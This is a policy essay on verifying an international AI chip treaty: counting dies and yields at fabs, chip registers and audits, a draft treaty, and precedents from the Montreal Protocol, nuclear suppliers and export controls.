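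Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for an AI chip that contains a single die of about 800 square millimetres, close to the size of an H100's. A standard formula gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer 300 mm across, where the second term allows for those lost at the edge:

*π × 300² ÷ (4 × 800) − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 800) ≈ 88 − 24, or about 64*

The unusable rim and the gaps left for cutting take away a few more, so 60 dies per wafer is a reasonable figure. The fab would then print 600,000 dies a month.

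Some of the chips a factory makes are defective. The share that work, called the yield, changes as a manufacturing process matures, and companies guard it closely. If a factory made 600,000 chips a month and inspectors knew only that the yield was between 70 and 75 per cent, it could have made anywhere from 420,000 to 450,000 working chips. Inspectors would be unable to account for as many as 30,000 chips a month, or 360,000 a year.

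That is a serious gap. The strictest proposed treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Performing that many would take 16 H100s about two years, but it would take 30,000 of them about nine hours if speed rose in proportion to the number of chips.

Yield also depends partly on a business decision about which dies to accept. A full H100 die has 144 processing blocks, but the main version of the chip uses only 132, so a die with a few faulty blocks can still pass. Another die may fail as an H100 and still work as a cheaper product. A fab that wanted to hide good dies could therefore set a high standard and report them as rejects.

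Inspectors at the test stage would not need to know the yield, because passed and failed dies must add up to 600,000. Suppose the fab achieves a yield of 75 per cent but declares 70. It must then show the inspectors 180,000 rejects, but only 150,000 dies are bad. If it has removed the 30,000 undeclared good dies, the pile will be visibly short. If it has left them there to collect later, one reject in six works, and retesting 30 at random would find at least one good die with a probability of 99.6 per cent. The fab could still fill the gap with bad dies from undeclared wafers, so inspectors would also have to count wafers at the start of the line.

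Counting at the packaging plant also helps, even if done less thoroughly. If 435,000 good dies arrive and inspectors know only that packaging ruins 1 to 3 per cent of them, their count of working chips is uncertain by 8,700 instead of 30,000. Counting the ruined packages would remove most of the remaining uncertainty. At Rokkasho, by contrast, inspectors cannot count plutonium piece by piece when it is dissolved in acid.

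The rejects would need guarding until someone destroyed them. Thirty thousand bare dies of this size weigh about 43 kg and take up about 19 litres, so they would fit in the boot of a car. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors at factory gates could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. A similar rule for dies would cover almost every vehicle leaving a chip factory.

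### Where the proposals came from

Koopmanschap and Barten cite three earlier works for the idea of tracking chips from the factory. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) is about confirming where a chip is. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check how the owner had used the chips. This works only if inspectors know where the chips are, so Shavit also wanted the supply chain monitored to stop anyone from secretly stockpiling them. Girish Sastry and colleagues proposed an international register of AI chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that computing hardware can be detected, withheld and measured, and that its supply chain is concentrated. The UN Scientific Advisory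 Board gives much the same reasons, and lists the total number of AI chips in use among the things governments could verify.

Later authors turned this into lists of specific checks. Scher and Thiergart (2024) give the fullest list in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They propose that chipmakers register their production sites and that every firm in the supply chain document each transfer to create a chain of custody. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and stock audits to confirm that each fab had its declared capacity and was not making or distributing chips without permission.

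They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and a government could spread a large training run over many such clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion from satellite evidence. Satellites can usually pick out a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents by its cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container. Counting chips at the factory avoids this problem because it happens before a buyer can hide them in small buildings.

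Scher and Thiergart also rate how feasible each check is and how long it would take to prepare:

| Check | Feasibility | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs | High | Under 1 year |
| Register of each chip's owner and location | High | Under 1 year |
| Secure identity for each chip | High | 1 to 3 years |
| Tracking of raw materials and parts | Medium | 1 to 3 years |

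These are rough judgements, and they assume that governments worldwide already have strong political will for the checks, comparable to that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fab inspection scores well because it needs people and cameras rather than new technology. Even so, the same report lists centralising and tracking the chip supply chain among the tasks that should begin well before any agreement needs them.

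A secure identity takes longer because an ordinary serial number is easy to copy. Two chips with the same number would look like one in the register unless someone saw both. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each chip a secret cryptographic key, or identifying it by tiny physical differences that nobody can reproduce. A chip could use its key to prove its identity without revealing the key. Some existing chips have such a key, but it is unclear whether it would withstand an attack by a government that had the chip in its own laboratory.

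### Random audits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a lighter system. If a chip disappeared, whoever last held it according to the chain of custody would be responsible, so each company would have a reason to watch the next. Inspectors would audit the register at random, from fabs to data centres. The paper argues that they would not have to check every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many that a sample would probably expose the diversion.

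Checking a small random sample of chips would probably reveal a large diversion, but not a small one. If 30,000 of 20 million registered chips were missing, inspectors who looked for 2,000 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 100 were missing, they would have to look for about 600,000 to have the same chance.

However, random audits cannot find chips that were never registered, such as good dies that a fab passed off as rejects. The audits can replace a complete search of data centres, but someone still has to count the dies at the fab.

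### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt development of AI far more capable than people. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition with its own technical inspectorate.

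Under Article VI, on chip production, monitoring starts at fabrication and continues through memory, testing, packaging and assembly until each new AI chip is installed in a declared data centre. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until they can. The coalition's leaders may also cap total yearly production. The cap is meant to let owners replace old chips without building up a stock that a country could use after leaving the treaty.

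Under the draft treaty, members can normally sell each other AI chips if the inspectorate tracks the sale, but sales of chipmaking equipment need the agreement of both leading powers. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither. Chips wear out or become outdated within a few years, whereas a chip factory can supply a country for much longer.

Another article requires members to file a register of their chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. Broken chips count as working until someone destroys them under supervision. This last rule is written for chips in data centres, but applying it to a fab's rejects would deal with much of the yield problem.

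Scher and colleagues consider a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback if tracking fails. A ban would reduce the risk of diversion, but it would also prevent whatever useful work the chips could have done. It would not simplify inspection as much as the CFC ban did, because a fab would keep running to make other chips and inspectors would still have to check what was on the wafers.

Most of the proposals focus more on keeping records than on visiting fabs. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and six include production tracking, but only three include fab inspections and two a cap on production. They expect production tracking to remain workable even if an agreement has to cover much smaller amounts of computing power. They assess only technical feasibility, and warn that legal and commercial obstacles, or objections about sovereignty,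 may arise before the technical limits are reached.

### Fabs that do not know what they are making

An accurate count of the chips a factory makes does not show who ends up with them. In 2023 and 2024, the Chinese company Huawei obtained millions of processor dies from TSMC by using another firm, Sophgo, as a front, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). The dies came from a known fab that had strong commercial reasons to count them correctly, but the information about the customer was false.

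In January 2025, the United States tried to close this gap with a rule for fabs and packaging firms, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A fab often makes a die to someone else's design and may not know what the finished product will be. The rule therefore presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip until someone shows otherwise, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025).

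One way to overcome the presumption is to rely on a designer that the government has approved or authorised. An authorised designer must give the fab information about its customers, and the fab passes this on to the government, according to the law firm WSGR. Another way is for a trusted packaging firm to state that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029, according to another law firm, ArentFox Schiff.

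The rule therefore checks the same two stages a treaty might use, the fab and the packaging plant, but it relies on companies' statements and has no international inspectors. Its legal status has also been uncertain. In August 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked the government to confirm that the rule still applied. An announcement in May 2025 that a related rule would not be enforced had left room for fabs to argue that they could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks.

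### What counts as an AI chip

Fabs like TSMC's make processors for phones, laptops and cars as well as AI chips, often with the same manufacturing process. The 10,000 wafers a month in the example would be less than 1 per cent of what TSMC shipped in 2024. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could still easily tell the products apart, because current AI chips have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, the tables of numbers that AI models run on.

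Checking for high-bandwidth memory is more convincing at the packaging plant than at the fab. A die has no such memory until packaging, so fab inspectors would have to rely on the chip's design. They could check which masks the fab used on each batch of wafers and have an expert examine the design behind those masks. That would probably work but require much closer access than counting boxes at the gate.

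Any simple test also misclassifies some products. Apple's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion transistors, more than the 80 billion in an H100, so a transistor limit that covered the H100 would also cover the M3 Max. A test based on high-bandwidth memory would exclude the laptop chip, but it would also miss the AI processors made by the American firm Cerebras, which keep their memory on the chip. Cerebras makes one processor from each wafer, so the estimate of 60 dies per wafer would be wrong for its products.

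Companies can also design a chip to fall just outside a definition. In 2022 the United States restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections and could legally be exported to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues estimate that this training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit in their draft. The United States changed its definition in October 2023, about a year after the original rule.

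Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they set the limit on the cluster. Any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would need monitoring, whatever the individual chips were called. On the scale that American export rules use, an H100 scores 15,824, so the limit for a cluster is about 253,000. A company could not get around this limit by designing weaker chips. If each chip scored only 4,000, a customer's cluster would cross the limit with the 64th chip.

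But at the fab, inspectors have to decide which dies to count before anyone has connected them into clusters. The draft leaves the exact definitions of AI chips, and of the plants that make them, to an annex that nobody has written. It would also restrict research into better AI chips, so the definition should have fewer new designs to cover.

Gaming processors are the hardest products to classify. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis. Scher and Thiergart warn that if people learned to combine large numbers of them for training, monitoring could intrude on the privacy of ordinary owners. Scher and Thiergart also expect that whistleblowers or intelligence services would notice an attempt to collect enough of them. Detection seems likely if a project needs hundreds of thousands of gaming processors, but less likely if better software reduces the number to a few thousand.

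### From counting chips to checking their use

A complete count would show how many chips exist, but not what any of them was calculating. Its main value is that it tells inspectors how many chips they should be able to find:

*chips not located = chips that passed final test − chips found in declared data centres − chips destroyed under supervision*

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes software that would screen the work of monitored chips for forbidden research, and notes that the software's effectiveness depends on what share of the world's chips is monitored. Someone who breaks the rules would probably use a small data centre that inspectors did not know about.

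The draft treaty provides for monitoring the chips that inspectors can find, using people on site, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. If inspectors cannot confirm by these methods that the chips' use is permitted, the owner must switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check how people use an existing one, and they say it is unclear how hard checking use would be.

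Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes checks on exported chips that governments could introduce in about a year. These would help show whether a chip had reached its declared buyer, but they would begin only after the chip had left the factory.

The accuracy required of the count will also change over time. The IAEA can plan around 8 kg of plutonium because the physics of a bomb stays the same, but AI developers keep finding ways to train a model with less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given result falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, work that took 30,000 H100s when governments signed a treaty would take about 1,100 three years later, so a gap in the count that once seemed harmless could be large enough to matter. The draft lets the head of the inspectorate tighten the limits immediately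 in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it.

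## What the producers and their governments want

The argument's sixth premise is that the producers and their governments will accept checks. A small group of producers is easy to find, but it can also organise quickly, and a single refusal matters more than it would in a large one. In the 1990s, for example, the American pharmaceutical industry feared losing trade secrets and lobbied against a system of checks for the Biological Weapons Convention (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*), which still has no inspectors.

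A producer may also accept a limit on its output without accepting inspectors. The large CFC makers accepted limits, but the Montreal Protocol never required them to admit inspectors. Their case is therefore good evidence of why an industry might support a treaty, but much weaker evidence of whether it would accept inspection.

### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont opposed limits on CFCs for more than ten years. In the mid-1970s it warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans, and in 1980 it helped found a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit.

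Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont switched from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them largely because it expected to profit. The American ban on most CFC spray cans had left producers with too many plants, and competition kept prices flat in real terms for over a decade. DuPont's chemists had identified possible replacements by the late 1970s, but these cost more to make, and no customer would pay extra while CFCs remained on sale. A limit on CFCs would create a market for the replacements. DuPont expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12. It also expected less competition, because making them required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

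Higher prices can make up for a large fall in volume. If a substitute costs five times as much as a CFC, a producer that sells a fifth of its old tonnage earns the same revenue. In 1989 DuPont forecast that related chemicals, the HCFCs and HFCs, would replace 39 per cent of CFC use by 2000. At five times the price, those sales would have nearly doubled revenue from the business.

The company did less well than it had expected. By 1993 its forecast had fallen to 26 per cent, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). The main substitute for CFC-12 also became much cheaper than anyone had predicted. Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, put its price at about $7 a kilogram, slightly more than double the 1980s price of CFCs after inflation. With 26 per cent of the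 tonnage at about twice the price, revenue would be roughly half what it had been. Congress also taxed the extra profit that producers could make on the remaining CFCs. But DuPont made its decision in 1986, so any explanation of it should rest on the profit the company expected then.

DuPont's managers, however, said that they had followed the science, and one testified that nobody discussed money in the week of March 1988 when the company decided to stop making CFCs altogether. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the company had already turned towards substitutes two years before that decision, though they do not dismiss the science or the public alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont also feared that the United States would impose stricter rules alone, as it had with spray cans. American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of that earlier ban, while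 European firms carried on selling.

This last fear gave DuPont a reason to want its rivals checked, because a company that gives up a product loses sales to any competitor that secretly keeps making it. DuPont's support for the Protocol depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from the terms. The same reasoning does not apply to small producers, especially in developing countries. They could not make the new chemicals and stood to lose their business, and Maxwell and Briscoe call them the main losers.

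### Customers who stopped buying

Producers had much less money at stake than their customers. In 1987 American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs a year, but the goods and services that involved CFCs were worth $28 billion, according to the OECD. Falkner argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that these customers did as much as the chemical companies to determine how fast the phase-out went.

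Producers could coordinate because there were few of them. Thirteen of them joined in testing the safety of substitutes shortly after governments agreed the Protocol. Users, which ranged from repair shops to electronics multinationals, were too varied for that, and went in different directions:

- **Spray cans.** European manufacturers could have bought HCFC-22 from their existing suppliers. Most switched to hydrocarbons such as butane, which were cheaper once a factory had converted, and the CFC makers lost the business.
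- **Electronics.** Both the industry and the chemical companies had expected CFC-113 to be especially hard to replace. Firms such as AT&T found other ways to clean circuit boards, or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.
- **Refrigeration.** Manufacturers worked closely with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a replacement. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990.

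The producers did not control the outcome everywhere, even in refrigeration. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German firm to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90 per cent of the German household market. American safety rules kept them out of the United States, where the producers' HFCs prevailed.

Producers also disagreed among themselves. DuPont expanded production of HCFCs, while the British firm ICI moved faster into HFCs. Falkner finds that American and European governments then took different positions on how soon to restrict HCFCs. CFCs brought in only about 0.5 per cent of the German firm Hoechst's turnover, and its managers decided the business was not worth the bad publicity.

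Falkner's account weakens the idea that a treaty needs only to win over a few producers. It also suggests that the CFC makers gave way so readily because their customers were leaving and they had other products to sell. A company whose whole business is the controlled good would have more reason to resist.

### The ban on trade with non-members

Limits on a few large producers would have achieved little if new plants had opened in countries outside the treaty. The Protocol's members therefore agreed to stop trading the main CFCs and halons with those countries. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, which gives the rules as later amended, members had to ban imports from non-members from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. They also had to discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making these chemicals, and could not give new subsidies or credits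 for those exports.

A change in how members calculated their consumption reinforced the ban. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 30 of them to a non-member had to count all 100 as its own consumption, so exporters had a reason to urge their non-member customers to join.

The ban extended to some finished products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators, air conditioners and fire extinguishers. Members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as circuit boards. In 1993 their technical panel advised against this, because in many cases no test could show whether a factory had used CFCs to clean a board.

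The threat may still have worked before then. South Korea's production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and the country could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, much of it to countries that might soon refuse goods made with CFCs. It joined the protocol in 1992. The OECD treats this as perhaps the most important case, but notes that South Korea had other reasons to join, including access to new technology and a ten-year grace period.

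The OECD also found very few documented cases of producers moving to non-member countries. By 1997 only 24 countries had not joined, with a total of about 120 million people and no significant producer. The small number of moves cannot show how well the trade ban would have worked against a determined outsider, because nearly every country was a member. India and China had refused to join until richer members promised money, so the ban alone was not enough to bring in the two countries whose future production worried negotiators most. Duncan Brack, who wrote a book on the trade provisions, concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members.

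A non-member that obeyed the limits and submitted its figures was exempt from the ban and could trade like a member. Any country could therefore escape the penalty by changing its behaviour, whatever the members thought of its government.

### Paying plants to close

The trade ban did not stop production from growing in countries that had joined the treaty. In 1986 nine developing countries and 13 developed ones had CFC plants, and the developed countries made about 95 per cent of the total, according to Seidel and colleagues. Developing members could then legally expand production for more than a decade. The treaty also allowed rich countries to make some extra CFCs for them, partly so that those members would not need their own plants, but some built them anyway. China's consumption of CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone, nearly doubled from 46,600 tonnes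 in 1986 to 90,900 in 1994. India's almost tripled, to 7,000 tonnes.

CFCs are relatively simple to make, so many of the new plants were small. Before China closed its last large plants, it had shut 31 factories that made CFCs or halons, according to a report reposted by Global Policy Forum.

Richer members paid for most of these closures through the Protocol's Multilateral Fund. The fund approved $275 million to end CFC production in five developing countries, including $150 million for China in 1999 and $82 million for India in 2000. The payments were meant to cover lost profits and the early retirement of equipment. The total was slightly more than 1 per cent of the $21 billion the American government had expected the Protocol to cost the United States.

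The countries decided how to spend the money. China put $17 million of it into a plant to make 5,000 tonnes a year of an HFC, the same substitute DuPont was selling. Few companies sold the substitute, just as few made CFCs. Indian producers had tried to license the process from a foreign company, but were offered only very high fees, a minority share in a joint venture, or a licence that restricted exports.

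Payment created a risk that a producer would switch to another harmful chemical and ask for money again when governments banned that one. India's agreement ruled out a second payment for any CFC plant that switched to HCFCs. Governments have argued ever since over whether other converted plants should qualify. The fund later offered China up to $385 million to stop making HCFCs, but required it to dismantle production lines that made HCFCs only for controlled uses. Plants that took the money could not switch to making HCFCs as feedstock, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. Dismantling is much easier to check than a promise to run a plant below its capacity.

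Russia did not qualify for the fund because the Protocol did not class it as a developing country. It missed its deadline in 1996 and reported this itself, blaming the cost of adjustment. Members responded by recommending financial help from another source and restricting what Russia could export. Foreign donors later helped pay to close its plants, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000.

China closed its declared CFC capacity nearly three years early, according to the World Bank (2013), which ran the programme and so has an interest in calling it a success. The payments also secured outside checks on the declared plants' records, but no access to undeclared plants.

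### Nuclear suppliers and their customers

Governments that could make nuclear weapons material used their small number differently, to limit who else could get the technology. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven governments that exported nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, began to meet in London. The group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had grown by 1978, when it published guidelines asking members to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. France cancelled sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan in those years.

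The Non-Proliferation Treaty already barred its members from supplying nuclear material and processing equipment unless the IAEA could apply safeguards to the material. The suppliers' guidelines went further, so a country that accepted every inspection could still find no one willing to sell it a centrifuge plant. In 2011 the group adopted firmer conditions, including that a buyer of this technology should belong to the treaty and accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

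Countries without the technology objected that this rewrote the bargain. They had given up weapons in return for the treaty's recognition of an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. They also had little say in the guidelines, which were written by states that mostly had the technology already. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed refusing enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant, which would have made the division explicit. Other suppliers did not adopt the proposal. In 2008 the group exempted India from its usual safeguards condition, although India had never joined the treaty, which made it harder to argue that the rules rewarded good behaviour.

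Defenders of the restrictions answer that a country can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant, which is true only as long as suppliers are willing to sell. A government that has seen suppliers cancel contracts may therefore want its own plant, even if it has no interest in a bomb.

### Counting chips or refusing to sell them

The concentration of chip production could help with mutual verification, in which inspectors would count every treaty member's chips, including those of the countries that make them. It could also help with denial, in which the countries with the key firms refuse to sell to others. Discussions of AI treaties often conflate the two because both depend on the same few companies.

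| | Mutual verification | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Whose chips are limited | Every member's | Those of the excluded country |
| Whose agreement is needed | All the main producers and owners | The governments that host the key firms |
| What an owner gains by declaring chips | Legal supply in future | Nothing, and perhaps a penalty |
| Closest nuclear precedent | IAEA safeguards | Suppliers' guidelines |

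So far, governments have used this concentration to deny other countries the technology. American export controls cover both advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Since 2019 the Netherlands has refused to license exports of EUV machines to China, and in September 2023 it began to require licences for some of ASML's older machines. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its export licensing list in July 2023. Without the other two countries' controls, American controls on equipment would have had much less effect, because Chinese fabs could have bought many of the same machines from Dutch and Japanese companies.

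The companies did not want the restrictions. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips concerned, had about $17 billion in sales there in the year to January 2025. Neither has anything like DuPont's substitutes to sell to the customers it loses. A treaty that capped production everywhere might suit chipmakers better, since scarcity would raise prices and keep new competitors out, but they would give up sales in a fast-growing market.

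American policy on finished chips has also reversed more than once. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, and then allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. By November 2026 Congress was moving towards tighter controls, with chip-tracking requirements in the annual defence bill.

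China has responded with export restrictions of its own. It produces nearly all the world's gallium, a metal used in some kinds of chips, and has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earth elements, and in October it announced much wider controls, some of which would have applied to products made abroad with Chinese materials. The following month, as part of a trade truce, it suspended the wider controls for a year and also suspended the gallium and germanium ban. Chinese officials have also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips, which reduces the effect of any threat to withhold them.

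### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes turning export controls into a permanent system. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, members would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that failed to meet the safety and security standards of a new international AI agency. A country that later met the standards could buy the chips.

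The proposal relies heavily on having few producers. According to the proposal, each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Those companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement would need active support from only a handful of governments. A first version of the proposal's chip register could work with reports from just Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The restrictions would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

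A threat to cut off supplies works better for chips than it would for plutonium. Owners of old chips soon fall behind competitors who can buy new ones, so buyers have to stay in good standing with suppliers year after year. Countries with strict rules would also have a reason to refuse sales to a "compute haven" that attracted AI developers by having no such rules.

But the agency would probably not include China. The paper cites general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American fears of espionage. It acknowledges that critics could attack the agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing the world into countries that are allowed a dangerous capability and countries that are not. Large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it too. The paper argues that the agreement would at least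 offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the existing controls cut off completely.

That answer was stronger in September 2024, when the paper appeared, than after the decision on the H200. A Chinese company that can buy a strong chip by paying extra has less reason to accept an inspector to get one. China would also have to trust that complying would restore its access. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban exempted any country that complied, but if China were not part of the agency, its rivals would decide whether it had complied.

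### What China would gain

The largest benefit of a mutual agreement for China would be a limit on American computing power, which export controls do not restrain. China would also learn far more about American chips from inspections at TSMC and the memory makers than the United States would learn about Chinese ones. China might also regain a legal supply of advanced chips.

Nearly all the important plants are in countries allied with the United States or, in Taiwan's case, dependent on it for arms. When the United States and the Soviet Union kept inspectors at each other's missile factories, either side could expel the other's team if its own lost access. China has few advanced fabs, so it would have little leverage of this kind. It would need its own inspectors at the foreign plants, or instruments it had helped design, to trust a count that its rivals might otherwise falsify. Its government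 also claims Taiwan as part of China and would not want an inspection agreement to imply that Taiwan is a separate state.

China would have to open its own fabs as well. Inspectors there would learn how many working chips SMIC gets from each wafer, and so how far behind TSMC it is. American officials would value that information highly when deciding which machines to restrict next. China would therefore be helping the United States enforce its export controls if an inspection agreement left them in place.

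The starting point would be just as contentious. If a chip treaty set its limits relative to a baseline year, as the Montreal Protocol did, the United States would keep about seven times as much computing power as China, judging by customs records, even if both halved theirs. Pakistan has blocked a ban on new fissile material for much the same reason. The Protocol let poorer countries increase their CFC use for ten years while richer ones cut back, but the United States would find that concession much harder to make to its main competitor.

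The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty partly addresses these concerns by making China a joint leader and allowing tracked chip sales. But by signing it, China would also accept a veto on sales of chipmaking equipment, which the United States could use to keep China dependent on foreign plants for as long as the treaty lasted.

Chips that reached China illegally, perhaps a third of its total, would need separate treatment. Under a policy of denying China chips, their owners have every reason to hide them. Under a mutual agreement, the owners would need to register them, and few would do so unless the United States first promised not to prosecute the sellers or demand the chips back.

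## How long advanced chip production will stay concentrated

China would have less reason to accept an inspection agreement if it could make advanced chips on its own machines. Four changes could make advanced chip production less concentrated while a treaty is in force, and each would create a different problem for inspectors.

| Change | What becomes more numerous | What inspectors could still use |
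|---|---|---|
| TSMC builds fabs abroad | Sites and host governments | One company's records |
| Samsung, Intel and Rapidus win AI customers | Companies | ASML's list of EUV machines |
| China builds a supply chain without ASML | Suppliers of machines | Whatever China agrees to show |
| AI developers need less computing power | Fabs and chips that matter | The same records, with less room for error |

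### TSMC's new fabs

Most of TSMC's foreign expansion is in Arizona. By July 2026, its first fab there was increasing production and contributing to profits, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The third was due to receive its machines in September 2027, and workers were preparing the site of the fourth. In October, TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said the second fab would start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of schedule, according to 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*.

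TSMC committed another $100 billion in July to build at least four more fabs in Arizona, along with packaging plants. That brought its planned American investment to $265 billion, according to James (2026) in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*. Its second fab in Japan should start making 3-nanometre chips in 2028. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC accelerates second Arizona fab production to 2027 amid US demand* reports that the first Japanese fab opened at the end of 2024 and that another fab is under construction in Dresden. Both are for older kinds of chip.

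Taiwan will remain the centre of production for years, because TSMC is expanding there too. It plans another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). It is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. Inspectors would therefore have to track changes inside existing fabs as well as new construction.

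This expansion adds work for inspectors but barely weakens verification. The new fabs share one company's record-keeping, and the United States and Japan could join a treaty in their own names, which Taiwan could not easily do.

### Rivals that buy from ASML

Samsung and Intel also make advanced processors, but by 2025 neither had taken much of the AI chip business from TSMC. That July, Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla, with production planned in Texas. Intel began volume production with its newest process in Arizona late in the year, mainly for its own products. Rapidus, a start-up backed by the Japanese government, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and was aiming for mass production in 2027.

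TSMC's capacity shortage helps these rivals, because a designer that cannot get enough wafers has a reason to try another fab. Wei told investors in October that he had no intention of handing business to others.

All of these companies depend on ASML for EUV machines. So do the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron, according to Xataka's *ASML advierte*. The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* reports that Samsung has ordered roughly 20 EUV machines for a single plant in South Korea. ASML expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). An international register of these machines would therefore grow by about 145 in two years, which is still manageable.

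If more companies made advanced chips, inspectors would have to learn the yields of more factories and compare more customer records. But each company would have a commercial reason to report a competitor that exceeded its limit.

### SMIC's processes and yields

China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, relies on older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. To print fine patterns, these machines have to expose the same layer several times, and each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce defects.

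SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only about 20 per cent denser than N+3.

Defects matter more for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips are larger. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the defect rate of SMIC's 7-nanometre process near 0.14 per square centimetre, around twice TSMC's on two of its established processes, as Tom's Hardware reports. If defects fall at random, and any defect ruins a die, the share of working dies is:

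*yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)*

| Die | SMIC, 0.14 defects per cm² | TSMC, 0.07 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-sized, 100 mm² | 87% | 93% |
| Huawei Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 57% | 76% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, 665 mm² | 39% | 63% |

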